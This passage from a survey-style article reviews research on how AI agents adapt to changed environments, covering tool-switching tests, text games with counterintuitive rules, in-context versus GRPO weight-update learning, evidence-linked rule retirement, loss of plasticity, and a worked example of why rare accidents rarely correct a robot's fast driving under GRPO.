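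When Singh and colleagues used the instruction to tell the models what had changed, the models recovered 72% of their lost performance on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and diagnose the change, and the rest came from the difficulty of working around it.

Revising a plan goes unrewarded if the training environment never changes. Singh and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on several mixtures of 8,000 tasks. The table gives success rates on new tasks.

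| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half original, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent labeling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model much better at the original tasks but only slightly better at the altered ones. Adding altered tasks to the training mixture more than doubled success on new alterations, with little or no downside. The labels, such as "inspect", "diagnose" and "revise", helped further, but rewarding the agent for using them in certain patterns added almost nothing, and one such reward cut success on altered tasks to 25.1%. On a harder set of altered tasks, even the best mixture raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

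Sometimes an agent gets little information about what has changed. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave four models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, but only one group worked at a time. Which group worked could change without notice during a 90-turn session, and calls to the other groups failed without explanation. Ye adapted the test from a psychological one in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

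After the second switch, when the last of the three groups first began to work, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, while the other three models completed between 39% and 66%. GPT-5.5 did well by calling several groups at once, and only a quarter of its calls went to the working one. This strategy protects an agent against silent changes but would be a poor one where calls are expensive.

Ye then told the models to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. When a new group began to work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed it entirely in 36% of turns without this instruction and in none with it. MiMo-V2.5's miss rate rose from 34% to 44% with the instruction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell only from 61% to 52%. DeepSeek evidently could switch but did not do so reliably until told. The other two would need a different remedy, perhaps training.

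People seem to vary their plans more than agents do. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) compared agents with college students on 20 text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. When games repeated exactly, the similarity between actions in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the top three human players and 0.66 for agents. After a worse episode, those players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

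The students' advantage in score is less clear. Averaged across games, the best player's peak score was 84.3, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, reached 81.8. But Li and colleagues picked the best player in each game from 21 to 30 participants by peak score, while the agents' figures average several trials. Over all episodes, the same players averaged 53.5 and the agent 62.3. The underlying rules stayed fixed, so the games test how people and agents learn an unfamiliar world rather than how they respond when a familiar one changes.

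### Keeping a lesson in context or in weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared in-context adaptation with weight updates on 109 tasks, using a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tasks came from one code repository, one set of apps, one simulated laboratory and one database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task. The researchers scored the first round before the agent could learn from that task, so any improvement in that score had to come from earlier tasks.

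The study tested 14 ways of adapting. Four kept records of past attempts in context, two updated the weights, and eight did both. The two weight updates were GRPO and self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful attempt or feedback. The table gives average success rates over the four environments.

| Attempts kept in context | Weights fixed | Self-distillation | GRPO |
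|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Most recent, including failures | 46.3% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Most recent successes | 47.9% | 49.0% | 50.3% |
| Earliest, including failures | 43.5% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Earliest successes | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

Context alone raised success by 15 to 21 points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8. Adding GRPO to the best context method raised success by only about 2 points, which is close to the margin of error. On the database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment, GRPO alone did about as well as the best context method, so weight updates may catch up to context methods over longer periods.

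Learning in context led the agent to search less code, read less documentation and finish sooner, because its records already showed how the environment worked. But it also led the agent to skip checks that each new task still required. On the database, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query, and it gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

GRPO restored some of these checks while the agent continued to make fewer lookups. One task required splitting a $119 electricity bill four ways. In one attempt with context alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. With GRPO added, it calculated the correct $29.75 and read back the requests before submitting. All 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 without it. However, agents that checked more did not always succeed more often. On one database task, an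 agent with GRPO ran queries in every attempt and succeeded twice in 16, while one with self-distillation never ran any and succeeded six times.

These environments did not change during the test, and a change in conditions could reverse the ranking of the context methods. An agent that keeps only its earliest records would keep outdated advice indefinitely. An agent that keeps only successes would discard the records of broken boxes, the robot's best evidence that it should slow down. Each attempt also began in a fresh copy of the environment, whereas an agent working on a live database can't make 16 separate attempts at the same task.

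### Retiring a rule that experience has refuted

An agent that keeps lessons must drop them when they stop being true, which is harder if it has discarded the evidence behind them. In one game that Li and colleagues studied, players combine ingredients to make gems. After just one combination failed, an agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping complete records of past episodes matched or beat every method that condensed them into lessons. With Claude Opus 5, two of those methods did slightly better than complete records.

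Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, designed a system that condenses experience into rules but links each rule to its evidence. A rule has the form:

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will follow." A new rule is a hypothesis, and it can't guide decisions until enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it. When the system finds a counterexample, it narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the system stops using the rule to guide decisions but keeps the evidence in case later observations support the rule again. If repeated counterexamples leave the rule with no support, the system retires it.

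Wang and colleagues tested this in a grid game where only one of three keys opened a door. Halfway through the 40 episodes, the working key changed without notice. The table compares EvoBelief with the same language model without learned rules.

| Version of the game | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with door shut and hands empty | 61.7% | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
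| Door must be unlocked, then opened empty-handed | 78.3% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Easier control | 83.3% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |

The agent had spent its early episodes discovering the rule about the box, which stayed the same, so the rise from 61.7% to 95.0% doesn't mean the switch made the game easier. After the switch, the agent dropped the old rule about the key, experimented again and learned the new one.

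Without those experiments, EvoBelief did no better than the model without rules. Trying the wrong key wastes a few moves, but testing whether a box is breakable can destroy it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that costly or irreversible experiments would require explicit risk limits or human approval, and that environments with random outcomes would need statistical tests instead of simple counts. Otherwise, every glass that survived a fast trip would count against the rule that fast driving breaks glass.

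### Slow relearning and loss of plasticity

Agents that adapt by updating their weights can need more than a million steps of experience. Balloch also tested the opposite change, in which harmless lava became deadly and closed off the agents' usual shortcut. PPO needed 2.08 million steps to come close to its final performance, and DreamerV2 needed 1.05 million. WorldCloner, Balloch's own system, which learns explicit rules about its environment, needed 1.07 million. An episode lasted at most 640 steps, so even the two faster agents needed more than 1,600 episodes each. Balloch did not report how many of those episodes ended in the lava.

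Better exploration may not help much with this kind of change. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods and found that those encouraging randomness and varied experience generally adapted best, but the differences nearly disappeared when the change made the task harder.

Long training under the old conditions slows relearning by making the alternative behavior rarer. It may also reduce the network's ability to learn anything new, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) describes this problem. Ye suggests that remedies for it might also help language agents that get stuck in a routine.

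A robot might be slow to adopt gentle driving because it rarely tries it, or because its network has lost plasticity and become slow to learn. A few demonstrations can make a rare behavior common enough to reinforce, but they would help less with loss of plasticity. To find out which problem they have, engineers could train copies of the robot in the old simulator for a week, a month and a year, then use demonstrations to bring each copy to the same rate of gentle driving. If the copy with the longest training then improved most slowly, loss of plasticity would be the more likely explanation. Balloch's agents all trained for the same number of episodes before the change, so their slow recovery could have either cause.

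### When feedback comes too late

If the robot reviewed its decision too early, it would wrongly conclude that it shouldn't have waited for the porter. Twenty minutes after ringing, it has made 16 trips, whereas it would have made 20 by the old route. It doesn't match the old route's total until 12 minutes later.

An agent that wastes a resource isn't penalized until the resource runs out. For example, a robot that drives fast earns more reward than one that drives gently until its battery dies after 200 trips, when it has no charge left to save. It can learn from running out only once per shift, and this helps only if it remembers the next day. But the charge level falls throughout the shift, so a robot that can read its gauge and estimate its remaining trips can learn to save charge without running out first.

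A rare hazard may come with no such warning. Suppose one fast ten-minute run in 1,000 knocks over a laboratory cabinet, with a penalty equal to the reward for 10,000 deliveries. Fast driving delivers 10 parcels per run, but the penalty also averages 10 parcels per run, so the net average is 0. Gentle driving never hits the cabinet and averages 7, but the robot drives gently in only 1% of runs.

The chance of no accident in n fast runs is 0.999^n, so the robot needs about 3,000 fast runs to have a 95% chance of at least one accident. Until it has one, fast driving looks better.

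One accident is usually not enough for the robot to learn to slow down with GRPO, which compares runs in groups of eight. If all eight runs were fast, the updates to that choice cancel out because the runs' advantages add up to zero. The accident makes gentle driving more likely only if at least one of the other seven runs was gentle, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^7, or 6.8%. On average, the robot needs about 15 accidents, or 150,000 deliveries, to learn to slow down.

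The robot may never learn to drive gently under the usual form of GRPO, which divides advantages by the spread of rewards. In a group with one accident and one gentle run, the accident makes the spread so large that the gentle run gets an advantage of only about 0.4. In a group with one gentle run and no accident, the gentle run gets −2.6, and there are about 140 such groups for every one with an accident. On balance, training pushes the robot to drive fast, regardless of how many accidents it has.

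An agent that learns in context could need only one accident to adapt, if it records what happened, reads the record before later runs and acts on it. A fleet of robots could share that record. Engineers can also avoid the first real accident by staging one in a simulator, as CARL did with crashes, or by telling the robot where the cabinet is.
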